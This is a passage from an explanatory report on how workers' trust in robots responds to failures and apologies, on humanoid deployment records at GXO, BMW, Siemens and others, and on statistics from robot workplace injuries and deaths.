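The type of error may matter more than its timing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A confident bet on the robot scored +5 and a confident bet on the coin −5. Each participant saw one of eleven versions of the first video, with about 30 viewers per version. The table gives the average change in score after that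 video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin at the first attempt | – | +1.31 |

The failed grip is a control error, while taking the wrong object would usually come from a perception or reasoning error. People lost more confidence in the robot after the failed grip than after it smoothly took the wrong object, but the evidence for this difference is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.068, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what safety requires, because a robot that mistakes a worker's arm for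 a tote may also move smoothly.

People may also fail to notice an error. Violette and colleagues found that 42% of participants took the thermos video for a success, so the researchers added the stapler and the marker. Similarly, a robot that mistakes a worker for a pillar and passes 20 cm from her may look as if it is driving skilfully, and her trust could even rise.

Repeated errors reduce trust less when they are all of the same kind. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a physical robot, which placed four of the seven pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, either by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and their trust and ratings of the robot's intelligence fell less than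 those of participants who saw three different failures.

A predictable fault is easier to work around. If a gripper always slips on wet boxes, workers can keep their feet clear of them. But workers may also get used to the fault. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in the small NAO humanoid grew over several sessions while its error rate stayed constant. They also cite a study in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system, having learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. A worker cannot correct a missed detection this way unless something alerts her to it.

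None of the failures in the bottle and tangram experiments could hurt anyone. Morales, Carter and colleagues note in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* that researchers know little about how people react when a robot actually damages property or injures someone. Most of the evidence on trust therefore concerns dropped bottles and misplaced puzzle pieces. Reactions to a near miss with a 129 kg humanoid could be much stronger.

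### Apologies and successful work

In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained what had happened or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these strategies fully restored how trustworthy participants considered the robot.

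People's trust may still be well calibrated here. A co-worker that makes three mistakes in a short session is unreliable, and it is sensible to lower one's opinion of it. Robert worried that workers may bypass such a robot even after it improves. He warned that they could then perform worse and even lose their jobs.

Success after an error seems to restore trust better than anything the robot says. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, people gained about as much confidence in a robot arm that failed and then finished the job in the same video as in one that had not failed, and confidence did not differ significantly among the videos that ended in success. People who had seen only a failure also regained confidence after watching two successful lifts, though two lifts are weak evidence that a detector has stopped missing people. The experiment is hard to compare with Esterwood and Robert's,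 because the arm made one error and their robot made several.

The effect of an apology also depends on the listener and on what happens next. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, summarised by the online research archive CPS-VO, 100 people experienced three mistakes. People's existing attitudes to robots changed how well the repair strategies worked, especially promises. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response.

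In one experiment, the robot either ignored its failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake. People rated both kinds of acknowledgement above saying nothing, particularly after those two failures.

A robot can acknowledge an error only if its software detects the error. A force sensor may be enough to detect a slipped grip, but a robot that has failed to detect a worker has no record of an error to apologise for. If it apologises well for minor failures and says nothing after serious ones, workers may take its silence as a sign that all is well. An apology that restores trust without correcting the fault produces overtrust, so a maker should judge the apology by how close people stand to the robot afterwards as well as by their ratings of trust.

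### Needless stops

A robot that often stops for people who are not there annoys workers and slows the job. The closest comparison among these studies is the freezes in the bottle and tangram experiments, although freezing mid-grip differs from a protective stop. Confidence in the robot arm fell by 2.46 points when it froze for 15 seconds and then gave up. Confidence rose by 1.60 points when the arm finished the job after the freeze, slightly more than after a smooth success. People may object to the unfinished job more than to the pause.

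That would make the restart time important. Twenty 15-second pauses take up five minutes, about 1% of an eight-hour shift. If someone has to restart the robot by hand, as in the Siemens cell, and each restart takes two minutes, the same 20 stops take up 40 minutes, and workers have a much stronger reason to switch the sensor off.

People probably lose more trust in a robot that comes too close than in one that stops too often. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research on moving robots by Garcia and colleagues, in which violations of personal space lowered trust more steeply than abrupt stops did. This favours a cautious setting, at least when stops are occasional, but it does not show how people feel after many stops.

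False alarms can also produce overtrust. A worker who sees a robot stop for shadows and pallets may conclude that it will certainly stop for her, even though it could still miss someone lying on the floor.

If the operator responds to complaints by raising the detection threshold, the robot works more smoothly but misses more people. Workers would notice fewer errors and would probably trust the robot more just as it became more dangerous. They should therefore hear about a change to the threshold before they work with the robot again.

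### Speed, path and perceived safety

Robots can make people feel unsafe without making an error. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) examined a simulated loading and unloading task similar to ordinary warehouse work. The researchers varied the robot's shelf height, speed and path, and measured perceived safety, trust, mental workload, task performance and people's use of space around the robot. Speed and path had the largest effects, while shelf height made little difference.

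This is useful to operators because they can change a robot's speed and path in software. The finding on height may not carry over to humanoids, because a tall shelf on a wheeled base has no arms that reach out and people have less reason to fear it will fall on them.

People also differ in how they judge the same movement. Pandey and colleagues represent this with a safety score between 0 and 1:

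score = [(d − v²/(2A) − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the robot's speed toward the person, and A is the robot's maximum braking deceleration. D_min and D_max are the distances at which the score reaches 0 and 1 for a robot at rest, for example 0.46 m and 3.7 m. The exponent ρ varies by person and is higher for more cautious people.

Suppose a robot approaches a standing worker at 1.0 m/s from 2.6 m away and needs 0.35 m to brake, as in the earlier stopping example. The expression in square brackets is then 0.55, which is also the score for a person with ρ = 1. Someone with ρ = 0.5 would score the same situation at 0.74, and someone with ρ = 2 at 0.31. A speed that satisfies the stopping formula can therefore still frighten some workers on a shift.

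To estimate ρ, Pandey and colleagues ran a simulated rescue with 61 participants, mostly students, whose average age was 20. A wheeled robot travelled an 11 m route at 0.3 to 0.75 m/s. It carried 31 participants, and the other 30 stood by as it passed. Participants felt safer when the robot moved predictably and consistently. Their responses fell into a few types, so an operator might need only a few speed settings instead of one for each worker.

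People carried by the robot felt less safe after repeated trials, although the researchers had expected them to feel safer with practice. In the research on NAO, by contrast, trust grew despite constant errors. Lying on a moving robot differs from watching one. Trust in a robot's competence also differs from feeling physically safe, so a rise in one is poor evidence of a rise in the other.

### Surveys of workers and the public

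Experiments usually last an hour or less and use one robot. Surveys can reach people who have worked with robots for years, but only if the researchers look for them.

Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, used survey data and case studies of workplaces that had introduced advanced robots. It found that firms tend to assess physical safety but overlook psychological and social risks. Data from the EU's workplace safety agency linked work with robots to greater work intensity, more surveillance, less autonomy and a worse social environment. The case studies suggested that these problems came from management decisions rather than the technology itself.

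Those associations do not establish the cause, since firms with intense, closely monitored work may also be more likely to buy robots. Either way, a worker may dislike a robot because it sets the pace of her job, even if it has never made an error. She could then give it a low score on a trust questionnaire, and better detection would not improve that score. Eurofound found that involving workers in the design and introduction of robots could reduce some of the stress, particularly the initial uncertainty.

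Attitudes also depend on what people have read. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports a survey of 1,151 people in Germany, matched to the working population by age and gender. Each participant read a short invented newspaper article, either positive or negative, about how robots in production affect jobs, autonomy or safety. The positive safety article claimed that robots could reduce severe injuries by 30%, and the negative one claimed that robots could increase them by 30%.

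The articles shifted opinions slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that collaborative robots pose significant risks was 3.01 after a positive article and 3.37 after a negative one. Average confidence that the robots are safe was 4.44 after a positive article and 4.20 after a negative one. These differences were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. A viral video of a real robot striking someone could have a larger effect than a few sentences in an invented article.

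After reading a negative article, people who saw more risk in the robots also gave less weight to their benefits. In Brauner and colleagues' statistical model, each unit of perceived benefit then adds 0.63 units to the overall value people see in the robots if perceived risk is neutral (0). This falls by 0.32 for each unit of perceived risk, so at a risk of 0.5 it is 0.47. The researchers found no such interaction after a positive article. A manager who responds to workers' fears after an accident with productivity figures may therefore persuade fewer people than usual.

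Of the participants, 967 were employees. Brauner and colleagues asked whether they dealt with robots at work but do not report how many did. Many probably did not, because according to Eurofound only about one in five large EU companies had industrial robots in 2022, and the share was notably lower among smaller firms. The survey is good evidence of what a workforce may think before the first robot arrives. However, it measured only attitudes, and the experiments with the guide robot and the companion robot are a reason not to infer behaviour from attitudes.

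### Whether a human shape makes the loss of trust worse

A common worry is that people expect more of a humanoid robot and are then more disappointed when it fails. Expectancy violation theory makes this plausible because it predicts stronger negative reactions when events depart from what people have come to expect. Tabatabaei and colleagues use the theory to explain reactions to repeated failures.

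A direct test would need a humanlike and a machinelike robot that make the same error, with trust measured before and after. Suppose trust in the humanlike robot falls from 80 to 50 points and trust in the machinelike one falls from 60 to 45. The humanlike robot has lost twice as much trust but still has the higher score. An experimenter who measured trust only after the error would miss the larger loss and conclude that the human shape helped.

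The available experiments address only related questions. University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* reports that when a robot was more humanlike, explanations did more to restore its perceived integrity and benevolence, and apologies and denials did more to restore its perceived benevolence. This is some evidence against the idea that a human shape worsens the loss of trust. But integrity and benevolence concern the robot's apparent honesty and good intentions, and a worker in its path needs to know whether it can detect her.

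*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues) compared a small humanoid with a robot of another shape, each of which protested aloud against an operator's command. In the initial results, a humanoid appearance did not significantly affect how operators behaved. The result provides little evidence about fear, because a small robot's protest is very different from a full-size robot dropping a tote.

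People may trust a humanoid less than a functional-looking robot even before it makes an error. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier study by members of their group in which people trusted functional-looking production robots most. The gap in trust between functional and humanlike robots was much smaller in production than in care. If workers start with low expectations of a humanoid, their trust has less room to fall after an error.

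Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, found a similar preference when they asked 25 people to choose the safer-looking of two computer-generated images of streets in Seoul. Respondents chose a street with a humanoid over the same street without a robot in 28% of trials, and a street with a small delivery robot over one without a robot in 59%. When both images contained a robot, they chose the humanoid in 24%.

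Shape may not explain the result, because the humanoid was also larger and the instructions described it as a security patrol that could assist pedestrians, while the other robot delivered parcels and food. Respondents preferred the humanoid to an empty street in 19% of daytime trials and 37% at night, when some felt safer with a robot nearby and others worried that it might malfunction. The researchers recorded respondents' gender, age, education and income, which don't show whether someone has worked beside a robot. Still images also leave out movement, which had the largest effect in the loading study.

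For now, these studies give little support to the claim that a human shape makes people lose more trust after an error. They suggest that a humanoid may make people uneasy from the start. In a warehouse, this unease could lead workers to keep their distance at first, but that protection could fade as they got used to the robot.

### Who gets the blame

Workers and robots share responsibility for a job before anything goes wrong. *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, an early experiment on robotic co-workers, paired 292 students with a person, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot for a sorting and assembly task. The partner was a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. The researchers examined how much participants relied on their partner and how much responsibility they handed over. Participants kept more responsibility in some conditions than in others.

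Responsibility for finishing a task differs from blame for an injury, but the two are connected because a worker who has left the checking to the robot will not be watching when it goes wrong. In the tangram experiment, when the robot did not acknowledge its failure, the participant had to notice and correct the problem. If a warehouse worker missed such a problem, an investigator could easily call it carelessness, even if months of smooth operation had encouraged the inattention.

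People may also blame an accident on the part of it they can see. When a robot stumbles after mistaking a worker for a pillar, as in the earlier example, witnesses see only a person standing in the way of a falling machine. Without the robot's internal records, an employer could blame the worker for where she stood or the technician for the robot's balance, and fail to fix the detector.

Some workers may also blame themselves for a robot's error. In the 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Those participants were controlling the robot, whereas a worker in an aisle is only passing it. But a worker who thinks she caused a near miss by stepping out too quickly may keep trusting the robot and not report the incident, so the operator has no reason to check the detector.

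## Records from humanoids in factories and warehouses

Makers report success rates for humanoids at work that allow for about one failed lift per robot per hour, and about six per hour in one trial. In every report that describes the guarding, barriers keep people away from the robots. The records therefore show little about how often these robots would endanger someone in a shared aisle.

### Digit at GXO and Schaeffler

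Agility's Digit has the longest record of the robots discussed here. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. The logistics company GXO began a trial there in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. Automation World had reported a total of more than 300,000 orders in July 2025. Both figures can be right if a tote holds several orders, but neither is an exact count of lifts.

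Digit has loaded and unloaded an industrial washing machine for the bearing maker Schaeffler in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025, according to Carstens in Schaeffler's own article, *Welcome aboard Robo*. Futurism's *Call The Sitter*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the robot working eight hours a day inside a plexiglass enclosure. The robot could not yet detect people, and an Agility contractor watched it throughout the shift.

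Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains how the company came to rely on barriers. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Later versions have an onboard safety controller and a controlled (category 1) stop. Agility decided that even this did not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it has put every humanoid deployed in the field behind physical barriers.

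Agility told the US Senate Commerce Committee that its customers use Digit for material handling "alongside human coworkers", and NVIDIA writes that the robots at GXO work "alongside human crews". Both statements can be true when a plexiglass wall separates the robots from the people. Readers who take "alongside" to mean a shared aisle would mistake thousands of hours of fenced work for evidence about unfenced work.

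### What the 65,000 hours include

Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, according to Agility's stock market filing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* attributes the hours to Digit's earlier models in general, so some probably predate the current Digit 4. MoveTheNeedle.news still gave the same rounded figure in November 2026, two months after Crowe. Either the robots added few hours in that time or Agility did not update the total.

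At a trade show in 2025, a Digit moved 66 totes an hour. At that speed, the 100,000 totes at GXO would take about 1,500 hours, or 2% of the total hours. The rest must come from slower work, other sites, later lifts or waiting.

Revenue also suggests that paid work was limited. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) puts 2025 income from deployments and services at $213,349. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, this would pay for about 25 months of work by one robot, or at most 18,000 hours running nonstop. This comparison is loose because customers may have paid less for older robots, run unpaid pilots or bought the machines outright. The revenue does not contradict the 65,000 hours, but it is a reason to ask how many of them were routine production.

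Agility's customers also include Toyota's Canadian factories and the retailer Mercado Libre, which has agreed to use Digit in Texas. Amazon has completed several pilots, and an Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that the company looks forward to working with Amazon again after Agility launches its next robot. GXO plans to start using Digit 4 at two more warehouses in early 2027 and to switch to Digit 5, which is designed to share floors with people, when it becomes available. There is therefore no substantial record yet of Digit working for customers without barriers.

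### Humanoids at BMW, Siemens, Bosch and ZhaoFeng

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts for welding. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) reports that it supported the production of more than 30,000 cars in 10 months, while its maker, Figure AI, describes an 11-month deployment. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of parts placed per car and the number of failed placements. If the robot placed one part in each of 30,000 cars, a 99% success rate would mean 300 failures and a 99.9% rate would mean 30.

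The next model, Figure 03, is to take unsorted components out of large containers at Spartanburg and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. Its soft outer parts should reduce the harm from a collision, though even a padded arm struck hard in Wang and colleagues' punching-bag test. BMW is also testing humanoids in Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). A photo caption in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) still described the Spartanburg robots as undergoing field tests in August.

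The British company Humanoid tested its HMND 01 robot at a Siemens factory in Germany. The Bulgarian business paper Banker reports that the robot moved about 60 containers an hour, worked on its own for more than eight hours and completed over 90% of its tasks. In March 2026, robots of the same type moved boxes of five sizes from a conveyor to a trolley at a Bosch site in Bühl. Engadget's *Humanoid taps Bosch for humanoid robot production* quotes Humanoid's claim that they showed "full capability" but gives no success rate.

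HMND 01 comes in two versions. One walks at up to about 1.5 m/s and weighs 90 kg. The other has a wheeled base, reaches 2.0 m/s and weighs 300 kg. In the collision model used earlier, the wheeled version exceeds the illustrative force limit for the chest if it drives into someone with its whole mass at more than 0.30 m/s, so a wheeled base does not make contact safe at working speed.

Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load and unload parts in a workshop of ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 training grasps. The disturbances the article lists on the line include oil on the floor, changing light and staff moving around, so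 people may come near the robots. The article does not describe any guarding.

In the following table, a dash means that these accounts give no figure or description.

| Robot and site | Task | Amount of work | Success rate | Guarding | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO | Totes to conveyors | Over 100,000 totes | About 98% | Work cell | Agility and GXO |
| Digit, Schaeffler | Loading a washing machine | Eight hours a day | – | Plexiglass enclosure | Press |
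| Figure 02, BMW | Sheet metal for welding | 30,000 cars in 10 months | – | – | BMW and Figure AI |
| HMND 01, Siemens | Moving containers | About 60 an hour for over eight hours | Over 90% | – | Press |
| HMND 01, Bosch | Boxes to a trolley | Five sizes of box | – | – | Humanoid |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading and unloading parts | 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours | Over 98% | – | Press |

Several of the customers have a financial interest in the robots. The Robot Report describes Schaeffler as both a customer of Agility and an investor in it. Amazon is another investor, and Bosch is to help mass-produce HMND 01. Sankar calculates that nearly two-thirds of Agility's sales in 2025 went to related parties. A customer's praise is weaker evidence when the customer also gains from the maker's success, though this does not make the figures wrong.

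### Failures per hour

Even with a 98% success rate, a robot that makes many lifts can fail often. At ZhaoFeng, 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours is 60 parts an hour, so a 98% success rate would mean 1.2 failures an hour. At Siemens, 60 containers an hour for eight hours is 480 containers, so a 90% success rate would mean 48 failures. These failure counts are upper limits, because the reported success rates were above 98% and 90%.

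| Robot | Items per hour | Maximum failure rate | Failures per hour | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 10 |
| Digit at a trade show | 66 | 2% | 1.3 | 11 |
| HMND 01 at Siemens | 60 | 10% | 6.0 | 48 |

If "accuracy" means the share of totes that Digit moved correctly, Agility's figure of about 98% at GXO would mean around 2,000 failures in 100,000 totes.

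City News Service does not say whether ZhaoFeng's 1,000 hours are for each robot or for all of them combined. It mentions about a dozen robots in one place and 15 in another. If the hours are a total, each robot ran for only 67 to 83 hours in the year, or about two working weeks. If they are for each robot and each part needed only one handling, a robot would have moved about four parts an hour. A loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, so it would have stood idle for about 96% of the time. The per-robot reading therefore makes sense only if each part passes through many of the workstations. With 15 robots and 15 handlings per part, each robot again handles 60 parts an hour and fails up to 1.2 times, but the whole workshop then has up to 18 failures an hour.

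A success rate also depends on whether retries count. If a robot may retry a failed grasp once and only the final result counts, it needs to succeed on only 86% of individual attempts to reach a 98% success rate, assuming the same odds both times. At 60 parts an hour, about eight first grasps would fail every hour, and any of those failures could drop a part on the floor.

### How a failed grasp brings a person to the robot

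A failed grasp inside a work cell can endanger a worker indirectly. A bearing that slips out of the gripper lands where nobody is standing, but it may jam a machine or block the robot's path, and then a worker has to fetch it. She opens the gate, which should stop the robot, picks up the part, leaves and restarts the work. The barrier doesn't protect her while she is inside.

A legged robot that has stopped but is still balancing can fall on a nearby worker. A colleague may restart it without noticing her behind a machine. If the full shutdown procedure takes two minutes and the part she needs is just within reach, she may be tempted to grab it while the robot is still running.

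Such visits can be frequent. At 1.2 failures an hour, a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year fails 7,200 times. If one failure in ten needs a person (an invented share), someone enters the robot's cell 720 times a year. The 150-robot warehouse in the earlier examples would have 108,000 entries. If staff skipped the stop procedure on one entry in 1,000, someone would stand next to a running robot 108 times a year. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99.8% would cut failures, and therefore entries, by nine-tenths. Better grasping therefore makes a fenced robot safer, even though it doesn't improve the robot's ability to detect people.

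Without a fenced cell, a worker can walk up to the robot without opening a gate. Whether the robot then stops depends on its sensors, and she may have to crouch in front of it to pick something up.

The contractor at Schaeffler makes the record harder to interpret. Someone who watches one robot all day and knows its faults can probably clear a jam more safely than a worker in a hurry, but a warehouse with 150 robots is unlikely to employ a watcher for each one. If the watcher also corrects the robot before an error is counted as a failure, the success rate overstates what the robot can do alone. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) advises buyers to ask about human intervention as well as output and downtime.

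### Hours inside a cell and the risk outside it

The expected number of injuries is roughly the operating hours times the encounters with people per hour times the chance of injury per encounter. A work cell reduces encounters to almost none, so a long record without injuries can come from a dangerous robot as well as a safe one.

A hypothetical robot injures someone in one of every 100,000 encounters. On a shared floor where it meets ten people an hour, it has 650,000 encounters in 65,000 hours and causes 6.5 injuries on average. Its chance of injuring no one is about one in 700. Inside a cell that someone enters once every ten hours, it has 6,500 encounters in the same time and a 94% chance of injuring no one, even if each entry is as dangerous as an encounter on the shared floor. If a Digit cannot detect people at all, its operating hours do not test detection.

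The hours a robot works inside a fenced cell are still useful evidence about control errors. Its joints wear out and its feet slip whether or not anyone is nearby, so how often it falls in the cell would be a fair first estimate for similar work outside. That estimate would probably be too low for a busy warehouse, where the robot would have to stop and step aside for people more often.

Even for work inside a cell, 65,000 hours is a short record for rare events. If serious injuries happen at a constant average rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is

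λ = 3 / T

Under the statistical rule of three, if nobody suffered a serious injury in Agility's 65,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet running 900,000 hours a year would have about 40 serious injuries annually. The true rate may be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to establish that. A clean record of 1,000 hours, as at ZhaoFeng, would be consistent with a rate as high as one injury in 330 hours, and the eight-hour trial at Siemens with one in less than three hours. Establishing a rate below one in a million hours would take three million hours without an injury, 46 times Agility's total.

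The calculation also assumes that someone recorded every serious injury. If a serious injury had only a 50% chance of being recorded, the limit would double to about one in 11,000 hours. The calculation assumes a constant rate too, although the hours come from several models of Digit with different safety systems. A maker is more likely to advertise its hours if they have gone well, so published records will look safer than the industry as a whole.

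### Near misses, falls and stops

The developers promote these robots with figures for hours, parts and success rates, but their announcements and the press reports on these deployments give no counts of near misses, falls, protective stops or missed detections. Some of the data probably exist. Punto Informatico reports that Agility's fleet software tracks the average time between incidents. City News Service writes that the average time between failures at ZhaoFeng has met the required standard, but gives neither the time nor the standard.

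Such counts would be more informative than an absence of injuries because the events happen more often than injuries do. If Agility had recorded 30 falls in 65,000 hours (an invented number), the true rate would lie between about one fall in 1,500 hours and one in 3,200, at 95% confidence. An operator could use that range to decide how much space to leave around the robot. Comparing rates from year to year would also show whether a new model or a software update had made falls more common.

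A count of protective stops would need to include the reason for each one. Twenty stops in a shift could mean that workers often come too close, which calls for a different aisle layout, or that the detector raises many false alarms, which calls for a better detector. Near misses are harder to count because witnesses have to report them. The robot could record some of them automatically from its distance measurements, such as every time a person was within 50 cm while an arm was moving.

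Missed detections would not appear in those measurements. Finding them takes an independent sensor, such as a ceiling camera, and staff who compare its images with the robot's log. Checking every hour would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough. If staff reviewed 3,000 encounters and found no misses, the rule of three would put the miss rate in similar encounters below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Agility says in *Built for the Real World* that AI safety requires measuring performance, including the detection of AI failures, and continuing to monitor robots in use. Ticong reports that the company will collect operational and safety data from the first Digit 5 robots before it deploys them more widely.

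Far more data could soon exist. City News Service cites a forecast that shipments of humanoids in China will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. If a tenth of the 2026 robots each worked 1,000 hours in a year, they would work more than six million hours in total. If injury records were complete and shared, that would be enough to test for a rate of one serious injury in two million hours.

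## Accident reports, public incidents and a safety lawsuit

Accident records for industrial robots go back more than 40 years, and many of the deaths in them occurred when a robot moved while someone was repairing, cleaning or unjamming it. Humanoids have no comparable record. The public evidence on them is mainly filmed mishaps, most with no published cause, and a lawsuit whose claims remain unproven.

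### Deaths during maintenance

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal work injuries for accidents with robots and confirmed 41 deaths, 32 of them in manufacturing.

| Circumstance | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot made contact while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
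| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 | 59% |
| Description mentions a robot arm | 19 | 46% |
| Description mentions a robot cell, cage or light curtain | 10 | 24% |
| Robot was mobile | 7 | 17% |

Of the 24 descriptions that mention maintenance, 17 specify the task. In 12 of those, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A humanoid's failed grasp can also cause a jam in its work cell that someone has to clear.

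Layne also describes deaths that safety investigators examined in detail, including several in which a machine started unexpectedly. A robotic platform struck a worker after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor. An injection moulding machine began its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In each case the robot still had power because nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. Lockout means securing the power switch in the off position so that a colleague cannot restart the machine.

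Lockout takes longer with a legged humanoid, because someone has to make it sit or hang it from a frame before cutting the power.

The records of these deaths are good evidence of when people come within reach of a robot, but poor evidence of how often a learned detector would miss them. Layne judges that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which typically follow a fixed program and do not detect people. The first American robot death, at a car plant in 1979, is an extreme example. The arm kept working after it struck the worker, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

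### Severe injuries

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) covers 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, drawn from reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after mostly nonfatal events such as amputations and hospital admissions. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures, especially of the legs.

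A humanoid poses both hazards, because its grippers can crush a finger and its body moves among people's legs. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. Most person detectors in the tests described earlier look for a whole body. Even if such a detector locates a worker correctly, the robot may not detect her finger between its gripper and a tote.

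South Korean records cover a wider range of accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, or about 34 a year. Manufacturing accounted for 355 (96%) but used 89% of the country's industrial robots. Manufacturing therefore had about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. The difference could come from heavier robots, more frequent maintenance or better reporting.

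### Why the counts are uncertain

The American census had no injury code specifically for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He believes this search missed some deaths. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne's 41, although it covers two fewer years. Different search terms or definitions of a robot could explain the gap.

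Keyword searches can also return cases that robots did not cause. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a report of a robot arm crushing a worker's chest in February 2024, but also one of an employee dying of natural causes in April 2023. Layne therefore read each description before counting a death. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026), a later study of injury claims, also had to rely on keywords.

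The official codes also fail to identify many of the deaths that involved maintenance. They classify 11 of the 41 deaths Layne examined as people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning, but the written descriptions mention maintenance in 24. The true number could be higher, because some descriptions are too short to show whether maintenance was involved.

Descriptions mentioned maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 after that, but fuller descriptions alone could account for the apparent rise. The census had more space for descriptions in its later years, and the number of descriptions that named the type of robot also doubled, from 10 to 20.

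The total number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each of Layne's five periods, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed a roughly similar trend, deaths per robot fell. Layne does not calculate a rate, which would require the number of robots in use and the hours people spent near them.

Robots might also raise injury rates without touching anyone, for example by setting a faster pace of work. A search for accidents involving robots would miss a back strain caused by that pace. Fortune (2023) cites an investigation by the news outlet Reveal, which found higher injury rates at Amazon's more automated warehouses. Amazon disputes that its warehouses are unusually dangerous and says its overall injury rate is about average for the industry.

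### A death in South Korea and an injury at Tesla

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packaging plant in South Korea killed a man from the company that installed it. He was checking whether the robot worked properly when it gripped him and pinned him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. Early press reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of produce, which would be a perception error. The website Humanoid Liability instead reports that police thought human error was more likely than a malfunction.

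According to the same account, the robot was a simple lifting machine without advanced AI. Such a machine may respond to anything that triggers its sensor, without classifying it as a person or a box. In that case, saying the robot "mistook a man for a box" describes the result but not the cause. The incident is best classified as suspected operator error, with the cause not established. Even that may be unfair to the man who died, because nobody can test a robot's movements with the power off. His employer or the plant could have given him a slow test mode or a handheld stop device.

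The injury at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas, happened in 2021 but became widely known only in late 2023. According to press accounts, an engineer was working among robots that were supposed to be off for maintenance, but one still had power and pinned him. Humanoid Liability reports that Tesla's injury report recorded a "laceration, cut or open wound". If the press accounts are right, this was the kind of operator error that lockout prevents. The machine was an ordinary factory arm, so the case is not evidence about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

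### Humanoids that struck people or fell

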